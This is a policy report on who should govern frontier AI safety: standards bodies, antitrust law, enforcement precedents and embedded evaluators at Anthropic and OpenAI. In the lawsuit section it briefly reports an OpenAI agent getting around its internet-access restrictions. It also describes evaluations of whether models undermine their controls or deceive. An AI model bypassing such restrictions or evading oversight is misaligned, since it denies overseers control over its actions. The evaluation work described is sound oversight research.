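On 13 September 2026, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of using fear to win control over their competitors. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he says a few dominant companies want to write the safety standards for the whole world, decide how fast AI advances, and have competition law relaxed so they can do this. He accepts that AI needs guardrails and says the dispute is over who writes them.

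Gomez offers two precedents. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) designated three credit-rating agencies for use in its capital rules, without publishing criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. In 1985, European car manufacturers won an exemption from competition law after arguing that cars were so complex that manufacturers needed control over who could sell and service them. In both cases, a judgement about quality also decided who could enter a market. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would risk restricting entry in the same way when it set qualifications for auditors.

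Two days later, Gomez told an investment summit in Toronto that solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He also praised President Trump's opposition to self-regulation. Trump is an awkward ally for someone who wants government-led safeguards, because The Straits Times reports that he had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

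OpenAI defended the talks that day without naming Gomez. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that it was better for companies to work together on safety, as airlines have done, and that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). But Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that AI companies seemed to be asking for barriers to entry, which "sure sounds like moat digging". The legal question of whether the companies need a waiver is separate from whether their rules would be fair.

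Lehane had written earlier in September that industry standards would "complement — not replace" mandatory federal safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. That would answer part of Gomez's objection if the federal safeguards existed. Without them, the voluntary standards would be the only common rules, and Cohere would have no vote unless the founders let it in.

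Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that a cartel will form, because Mark Zuckerberg wants no part of one and technology executives are too competitive. These are good reasons to doubt that the laboratories could agree to slow down together and keep to it, but poor reasons to trust their standards. The steel makers also competed with one another, yet they cooperated against plastic.

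Cohere sells AI systems to banks and defence ministries, so it also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its charge is premature, since the Authority has not written any rules, but it is a fair warning because the Authority's three founders have not said who else may join.

### Who writes the standards for Europe's AI Act?

Companies also have a large presence on an existing committee, JTC 21, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up to write technical standards for the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission accepts such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the law.

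In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of this committee and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil-society groups. Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from American companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google.

The count shows who participates, but not whose preferences end up in the standard. Companies with opposing interests can check one another. A bank that buys AI may want stricter tests than the developer that sells it, and a consultant may work for either. National standards bodies also vote on the final texts. But most of the work is drafting, and a civil-society group that can pay for only one part-time expert can't follow every working group.

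The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards bodies in the United States, has a more useful measure of balance. For safety standards, no single interest category may hold more than a third of the seats on the voting body. Producers and users are normally separate categories. By that measure, the important figure for JTC 21 would be the share held by companies that sell AI, which cannot be worked out from the 55%.

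### Would an independent board be enough?

Thomas recommends that independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. He cites the brokers' regulator FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. But if the 10 industry governors vote together, they need only two of the 12 public governors to pass a rule and only one to block it.

The choice of independents therefore matters as much as their number. Under Thomas's plan, a nominating committee would propose candidates, and each would need a majority of both the industry governors and the sitting independents. The supervising agency could veto their choice. Only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Thomas wants independents whom the industry respects, but on a board like FINRA's, five industry governors could block a candidate simply because she had criticised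 their companies. Likewise, the sitting independents could block a candidate who was too friendly to the industry.

In 1996 the SEC found that dealers had too much influence over the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, which had failed to act when dealers discouraged price competition. The association agreed to give at least half its board seats to people from outside the industry and to spend $100 million more on surveillance and enforcement. The SEC introduced new trading rules at about the same time. Trading became cheaper for investors, but nobody can tell how much the new board contributed.

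Thomas prefers to fill the industry seats by election rather than reserve one for each company. A governor who needs votes from several developers is less free to push a rule that helps only one of them, and elections keep the board small. He would give each founding company its own seat at first if politics required it, then switch to elections once enough companies had joined.

Elections can also make matters worse for small members. Suppose five developers elect three governors, and each developer has one vote for every seat. Three large developers that vote together will win all three seats, whereas the two small ones would hold two of five seats if every company had a reserved seat. If each developer had only one vote in total, the small ones could be sure of one elected seat by voting for the same candidate, because their two votes would beat any rival with one. FINRA deals with the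 problem by holding separate elections for some governors among small, medium and large firms. This guarantees small firms a voice, but there is little evidence on whether it changes the rules.

Even a balanced board might miss the kind of capture that hurt Hydrolevel. In Thomas's design, experts on loan from member companies would help the technical staff draft the rules that the board approves. He expects permanent staff to become loyal to the organisation, but the borrowed experts will return to their employers. If most of them came from one developer, the board might see only drafts that suited that developer.

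### Money, dissent and limits on votes

Thomas's levy on computing is meant to keep any one developer from controlling the budget. The best evidence on whether funding matters comes from auditors rather than standards bodies. In Gujarat, India, factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned an auditor paid from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed payment, assignment and checking together, so central funding may not work alone. The results suggest that someone other than the AI developer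 should choose and pay the auditor.

Publishing dissent is easy, and it would have exposed the silent voters at the fire association's meeting. If each AI company had to publish its vote and its reasons, outsiders could see whether the company opposed a threshold only when its own model was about to cross it. But publicity does not reverse a decision. In Norway, the committee's objections were well known, and the country's vote still stood. Some dissent on AI would also have to stay confidential, for instance if an expert objected that a test missed a particular way to make a virus more dangerous. Thomas would give the developers' safety officers a joint committee with direct access to the board, which would let them raise such objections privately.

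Limits on votes stop only the simplest abuses. Sweden's rule of one vote per company caught a duplicate vote but didn't stop partners who had joined at the last minute from voting. Two AI companies with one vote each may also not be fully independent of each other, because one may own part of the other. According to AI Central, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic.

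A standards body can also limit how many seats one company's employees hold. Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many computers, began at Google and now belongs to a foundation. A company and its affiliates may together hold at most two of the seven seats on the Kubernetes steering committee. Under a similar limit of one-third, Anthropic could employ two of the eight Core Maintainers of its Model Context Protocol, instead of the four or more it had in early 2026. The Kubernetes limit prevents one employer from holding a majority, but the company with the most engineers can still do most of the work.

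An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues against concentrating authority in one organisation that could be captured. It proposes several private bodies, each supervised by an agency that already knows the subject. A body for hacking might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The government's AI testing centre would set common thresholds and a minimum standard for evaluations. An agency would make, or promptly review, any decision to punish a company or block a model. The bodies could audit one another, which might reveal which of them was too lenient.

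Having several bodies would also let developers shop for the most lenient regulator. The article acknowledges this risk and relies on the common minimum to contain it. Its account of the securities industry suggests that the minimum would need the backing of a strong agency. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the SEC ready to step in. By 1975 the exchanges had fallen short often enough that Congress gave the SEC more power to review their decisions and change their rules.

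## Can rivals lawfully agree on safety rules?

An industry standards body consists of competitors who make agreements with one another, and American antitrust law forbids some of those agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. It covers only agreements, so a company that decides alone to delay a model does not break it. If two companies promise each other the same delay, customers who lose money can sue and may recover three times their loss.

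Another section of the Act covers companies acting alone, but mainly those that use unfair methods to gain or keep a monopoly. A standard set by one company therefore carries little antitrust risk unless a dominant company uses it to shut out rivals. Copying a rival's published policy is also fairly safe, because copying is not an agreement. OpenAI, for example, borrowed from Anthropic's safety framework without promising Anthropic anything.

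An agreement among consortium members is usually easy to prove because they voted on it and kept minutes. A court then has to decide only whether the agreement unreasonably restrains trade, since the Supreme Court reads section 1 of the Sherman Act as banning only unreasonable restraints.

### Two ways to judge an agreement

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and restricting output in this category. If two developers agreed to charge at least $30 a month, they could not defend themselves by showing that $30 was a fair price.

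Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, for instance by making products worse. The defendants may then show that it also benefits competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Plaintiffs usually lose under the rule of reason, so which approach the court applies often decides the case.

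The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to judge some standards bodies under the rule of reason. To qualify, a body must write voluntary standards through an open and balanced process with a right of appeal. A qualifying body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting work owes actual rather than triple damages if found liable. The Act excludes price fixing and market division, and it does not protect the companies that take part in setting the standards.

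This would be of limited use to the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If its three founders alone decided who could join, it would struggle to show that its process was open and balanced. Even if the Authority qualified, a customer could still claim triple damages by suing Google, OpenAI and Anthropic instead.

The 2004 Act amended an older law on joint research and production that does protect the participating companies. Rivals could use that law to develop a hacking test together. It generally does not cover promises to limit each company's own research, so it offers little protection for a joint slowdown.

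### Why the engineers lost

The National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members in the 1970s. Its code of ethics barred them from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. A city planning a bridge could not compare prices from three engineers. It had to pick one, negotiate a fee, and start again with another if the two could not agree.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society answered the government's suit by arguing that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and produce dangerous buildings. The trial court ruled against it without deciding whether this was true, and the Supreme Court agreed that the answer did not matter. Under the rule of reason, defendants may argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. The Court reasoned that because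 so many products can injure people, an exception for dangerous ones would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute", and that engineers who wanted an exception had to ask Congress.

The Court did not allow the ban, even though a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. That weakens a reply AI developers might make, which is that their products endanger outsiders who have no say in what customers buy.

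The ruling left some room for professional rules that make competition work better. For example, a common test may help buyers who cannot judge a product's safety, and a court can count that benefit in the rule's favor. It is much harder to persuade a court that buyers should have fewer choices because they would choose badly.

Antitrust experts disagree about how much room this leaves for safety agreements. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that the case may prevent courts and agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all. Another thinks the rule of reason can handle legitimate cooperation. Both could be right about an agreement that does little harm to competition, because the defendants would not need to show that safety benefits outweigh the harm.

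### Tests, releases, customers and pace

A shared test is the easiest agreement to defend because each developer can still set its own prices and release dates, and customers can compare products more easily. *Professional Engineers* poses little threat to such a test. The danger is that members will use it against a rival, as in the disputes over plastic conduit and boiler controls, or punish developers that fail it. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer claimed that a trade association had arbitrarily denied its gas burner a seal of approval, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. An unfair test would have hurt the manufacturer much less if the gas companies had still supplied its customers.

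Release conditions are legally riskier. Suppose developers agree not to release any model above a set level of hacking ability without monitoring its users. Customers can then no longer buy an unmonitored model above that level. If the developers say that competition would otherwise force them to release dangerous models, they are repeating the engineers' argument. A stronger defense is that the rule gives customers an assurance of safety that no company could offer alone. Product safety standards are common, and a narrow condition developed through an open process could well survive a legal challenge.

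A recommendation that left each member to decide for itself would carry less legal risk, but members could ignore it whenever following it became expensive. Antitrust law thus gives a consortium a reason to prefer advice to binding rules, which makes its standards less likely to last.

The Supreme Court reached different results in two old cases relevant to agreements to refuse customers. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), it ruled against dress manufacturers who had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, even though the manufacturers claimed the copying was itself unlawful. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), it let cement makers exchange information that exposed fraudulent orders, because they had not agreed on how to respond to those orders.

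AI developers that shared evidence of confirmed misuse but decided separately whom to ban would be in much the same position as the cement makers. If they agreed to ban everyone on a common list, that would be more like the dress manufacturers' boycott, though a court would probably have less sympathy for the banned hackers than for the boycotted shops.

An agreement to slow development carries the greatest legal risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay of 12 September 2026 that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and development limits. According to Holland & Knight, the limits could apply to the computing power used in training, the design of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. A court could treat any of these as a restriction of output. The firm doubts that even a compelling safety argument would save an agreement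 that a court saw only as a restriction of output. It suggests that companies would be safer investing jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable.

In 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce pollution. They settled without a ruling on whether they had broken the law. AI developers who agreed to slow down would have a better justification, since they would be delaying a dangerous product rather than a safeguard, but under *Professional Engineers* that may not be enough to make the agreement lawful.

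### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they claim that the companies largely reached an illegal agreement on 12 September, when Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed the proposals in Amodei's essay within hours of its publication. They allege that slower progress harms subscribers by making their subscriptions worth less.

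The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs trace the talks to several months earlier. They cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories said competitive pressure was too strong for any one company to slow down alone.

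That statement could be more useful to the plaintiffs than the events of 12 September. Courts can treat a company's conduct as a sign of an agreement with others if it would make no sense for the company acting alone. The prisoner's dilemma is the industry's best argument for coordination, but it also suggests that if developers all slow down, they have probably made a deal.

The companies can argue that they only expressed the same opinion in public. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company could have made the same choice independently. Altman did promise in his response to give outside evaluators employee-like access, but that does not in itself slow anything down. OpenAI also had its own reason to pause training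 later that month, because one of its agents had got around the company's restrictions on internet access.

The reported arguments so far have been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration, which the subscribers opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused the separation. By early December, no reported ruling had decided whether the companies made an agreement or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

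Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation if the possible damages are large. Suppose a court found that an illegal slowdown had reduced the value of 10 million subscriptions by $2 a month for six months. The loss would be $120 million, and the companies would owe triple that amount, or $360 million.

### Does safety work need a waiver?

Amodei expected legal trouble and wrote in his essay that the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work, according to Fortune. NDTV Profit reported that Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, took the same view of the company's talks with Google and Anthropic, which had already been going on for several weeks.

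The two companies may not disagree about the law. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety rather than a joint slowdown. OpenAI is probably right that rivals can share warnings and develop tests without a waiver, and Amodei is right that limits on training would be much harder to defend.

Former enforcers have sided with OpenAI on ordinary safety work. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. As of mid-September, none had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos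 de la IA*. Three weeks later, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Such an exemption would allow considerably more than a narrow waiver for conversations.

| Possible protection | Who provides it | Protection from a Justice Department suit | Protection from a customer's suit |
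|---|---|---|---|
| Review letter | The Justice Department | Strong in practice, but the department can change its mind | None |
| General guidance | The Justice Department and the FTC | Strong in practice for the conduct described | None, though a court may find the guidance persuasive |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The president or a senior official, with the attorney general's approval | A legal defence | A legal defence |
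| Exemption in statute | Congress | As broad as the text | As broad as the text |
| The White House Accord | Nobody | Political only | None |

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which says whether the department currently intends to sue over a plan they have not yet carried out. In 2015 the department gave IEEE, an engineering body that writes standards for wireless networks, a favourable letter about its new patent policy. Five years later, under different leadership, the department wrote again to say that others had misread the letter and that parts of it were out of date. An AI consortium that relied on such a letter could have weaker protection after an election.

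In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of jailbreaks is similar. Woodward said in September that the department was considering updating this guidance to cover AI. Mondaq warns, however, that the 2014 statement does not settle whether companies may discuss capabilities, release dates or the pace of development. It adds that private plaintiffs could still sue over cooperation that officials accept.

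The Defense Production Act would give stronger protection. The government must first find that there may be a direct threat to national defence, and the attorney general must find that no less restrictive agreement would achieve the purpose. Companies that then follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Thomas would use the same procedure to set up a voluntary forerunner of his self-regulatory organization.

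The attorney general must consult the FTC's chairman before approving such an agreement. The current chairman, Ferguson, has accused AI companies of trying to shield themselves from competition, but The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving a personal opinion and that he said President Trump would set the policy.

Congress could remove the doubt by passing an antitrust exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed one for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to copy American models. According to a source quoted second-hand by Asianet Newsable, it became part of the annual defence bill. As reported, it would protect companies that warn each other about these dangers, but not companies that agree to slow down together. *Antitrust Uncertainty and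 AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports legislation to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) takes the opposite view and proposes ways to hold safety talks without an exemption.

Nearly all the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a special exemption, though many wanted guidance. One pointed out that guidance is easier to withdraw once technology has overtaken it, which is a good reason to prefer it for tests and warnings. For a binding slowdown, companies would need protection that lasted at least as long as their promises and also covered lawsuits by customers. Thomas would therefore write an antitrust exception for safety coordination into the law creating his organization. Finance offers some precedent. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the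 Supreme Court allowed the exchange to fix its members' commissions because Congress had put the Securities and Exchange Commission in charge of supervising those rates.

The White House Accord arguably lowers the antitrust risk, because its signatories promised to meet regularly and set standards, and an administration that invited rivals to do this would find it awkward to sue them for it. But the Accord is not a statute, and the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940). Oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and argued that government officials knew about the scheme and approved. The Court held that even if officials had tacitly approved, the companies had no immunity, because they had not obtained approval in the way Congress required. The Accord may therefore protect its signatories from a suit by this administration,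 but not from suits by their own subscribers.

### The European rules

The European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition, and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally raises no concern if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can get access to the standard on fair terms. If an agreement fails one of these conditions, the companies must examine its effects on the market, but it is not automatically illegal. A closed Authority with compulsory rules would fail at least two of the conditions. Companies can also break the law by agreeing not to exceed a standard. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better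 than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. AI developers that agreed on a minimum level of safeguards would need to leave each member free to do more.

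## What makes members comply?

Competition law may let developers agree on minimum safeguards, but the agreement will last only if breaking it has consequences. Enforcement consists of detection, a finding, a penalty and an appeal. Suppose a developer promises to spend ten days testing each new model's hacking ability and spends only four. If no outsider can see the test records, nobody detects the breach. If outsiders can see them but nobody has the authority to interpret the rule, the developer can argue that four days of automated tests were enough. Even after a clear finding, the developer stays six days ahead of its rivals unless a penalty follows. The developer also needs a way to appeal, because the finding may be wrong or may come from a panel that includes its competitors.

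### Chemical companies without penalties

In 1984 an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that the codes specified practices but not results. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose the amount, and a campaign to save office paper could count.

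One of the association's board members described its approach to compliance as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never had.

King and Lenox tested the programme with 1987 to 1996 data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but the members were large and owned about a third of the plants. American plants must report their toxic emissions to the government, so the researchers did not have to rely on what members told the association.

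To compare such different plants, the researchers first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry in each year. If 200-worker plants in one branch usually emitted 1,000 weighted pounds, one that emitted 1,300 was dirtier than expected.

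Members polluted more than expected for their size and branch, and after 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each company only with its own earlier record. That method relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. The researchers found no evidence in either analysis that membership sped up improvement, although the industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by almost half.

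King and Lenox think that poor performers joined partly to hide among better ones, and that members could then relax because outsiders found it hard to tell them apart. Non-members began to improve faster once the programme started, while members improved at the same pace as before. One possible reason is that critics turned their attention to non-members. A respected AI consortium could protect its members from criticism in the same way.

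Companies that choose to join may also differ from others in ways that affect pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this by looking at each company's other plants. If politicians press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for Dow, but the pressure should not directly change emissions at its Louisiana plant. The method would fail if Dow applied lessons from New Jersey in Louisiana. The researchers ran statistical tests for such problems.

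The data cover 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to comparable plants. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution, adjusted for plant size, by 7% to 9%. That increase is roughly equal to a year of reductions at the average plant, which was cutting this figure by 6% a year.

The same two researchers reached a very different result on accidents in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), where they estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by about 70% over the same years. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas its neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution. Advice without penalties may therefore be enough where a company already has good reason to follow it.

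The association later made the programme stricter. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to this research by saying it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. The trade magazine Chemical Processing later praised the programme's compulsory compliance and auditing. The two pollution studies don't cover the years after outside certification began in 2002, so they show that the earlier design was weak but not whether certification fixed it.

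### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. They knew that another accident at any one plant could turn the public against all of them. INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes staff from other operators, who know the work well enough to notice shortcuts.

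The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. Its report, *Deep Water* (2011), describes how INPO grades each plant and shows the grades to the operators' chief executives at a private meeting. A bad grade is embarrassing, and it is also expensive because the insurer that the operators jointly own considers the grades when setting premiums.

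INPO also has the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice given the commission an unfavourable assessment. In one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. They cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who credited INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents and called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Rees also noted that the industry had few companies and that regulation limited competition between them.

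It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. The government also tightened its own supervision after Three Mile Island.

The AI industry has some of INPO's features. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assess the risk from the AI agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. One team could therefore examine four rivals over the same period, but only because all four agreed.

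| | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Every plant, about every two years | Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, by invitation |
| Comparison between rivals | Grades that the other chief executives see | METR's pilot with four companies |
| Insurance | A jointly owned insurer that considers the grades | No equivalent |
| Regulator | Can shut a plant | No American equivalent, though the European Commission can fine a developer or restrict its model |

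Insurance would be difficult to copy for AI. Thomas notes that private insurers together offer a nuclear plant a policy of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single airliner, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more. Insurers may be better at getting customers to take ordinary precautions. Thomas says that after decades of failure, they have recently made their customers harder to hack, mainly by insisting on old practices such as installing software updates promptly.

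AI developers would find it even harder to reproduce the operators' lack of competition. A utility with its own territory lost few customers by showing its procedures to an engineer from another state. AI developers sell to the same customers, so they are unlikely to let a rival's engineers watch a training run. They need inspectors who have the technical knowledge but don't work for a competitor.

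### How FINRA and the grid's regulator punish members

FINRA, the brokers' regulator, oversees more than 3,000 firms and has a budget of $1.3 billion. It monitors and examines them, investigates suspected breaches, and can fine a firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. A bar is severe because brokers have no other body to register with.

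Courts have restricted expulsion because it can close a firm. When FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities through a fast procedure, a federal appeals court concluded early in the case that FINRA probably could not do so before the SEC had reviewed the merits. A Cato Institute article on the case argues that an AI body with similar power would face similar limits. Expelling a frontier developer would therefore be slow, and the supervisor would need a quicker way to restrict a dangerous model in the meantime.

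FINRA's size has not always helped it detect breaches. Bernie Madoff ran a huge fraud while his firm was a member, and FINRA created a whistleblower office afterwards. Thomas expects a body with about a dozen AI developers to monitor its members more easily.

In August 2003 a blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress responded in 2005 by making reliability standards for the electricity grid compulsory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) enforces them through regional bodies that audit power companies, and it encourages companies to report their own breaches. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. A fine cannot take effect until at least 31 days after NERC notifies the federal energy regulator, and the company can ask the regulator to review it. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million fine against an unnamed company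 for 127 breaches of its security rules.

NERC cannot rely on expulsion as a penalty, because its rules bind everyone who owns or runs part of the main grid, and a city still needs electricity while its supplier is being punished. Hospitals and government agencies may come to depend just as heavily on an AI developer. Fines or limits on one model would then be more credible threats than a ban on the whole company.

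### What could an AI company or consortium do?

A developer can enforce its rules against its own customers, for example by cutting off a security firm that misuses a restricted model. But if Google thought OpenAI had skipped a test, Google could only complain, because it lacks the control over access that browser makers and card networks have. Google does sell computing power to Anthropic, but withholding it from a competitor on safety grounds would risk an antitrust suit.

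A consortium can expel a member, but the expelled developer can go on selling its models. By expelling a member, the Frontier Model Forum would lose one of its six fees, the member's warnings about jailbreaks, and any influence it had over the member's next decision. Expulsion benefits the other members only if being associated with the offender embarrasses them more than its absence weakens them. The chemical association evidently never thought an expulsion would meet that condition. King and Lenox add that antitrust law often limits the penalties a trade association can impose.

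Milder penalties might be more useful. A consortium could publicize the breach, report it privately to the other chief executives, as INPO does, or withdraw a certificate that large customers require. Withholding warnings about jailbreaks from the offender would be unwise, because that would also help attackers.

King and Lenox suggest that "informed outsiders" should impose penalties. A trade association knows the work but has its own interests. Journalists and campaigners are independent, but they often can't find out what happens inside a company.

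### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged employee-like access for embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can follow a model through training, while an outsider who tests the finished product cannot.

Six days later, Anthropic named its first evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a condition Accenture doesn't meet.

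METR is a more independent choice of evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that the team has six people, who get company hardware and office space. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, METR may also tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. METR is the only evaluator with these rights so far. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

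OpenAI announced its four assessors in November. The largest contrast with Anthropic is in the breadth of the work.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
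| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues | OpenAI approves employees in advance |
| Publication | No prior approval, apart from narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions and limits on using what employees say |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will at least know what it could not check. The other assignments at OpenAI are also narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR's first task concerns one large training run, and Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

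If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

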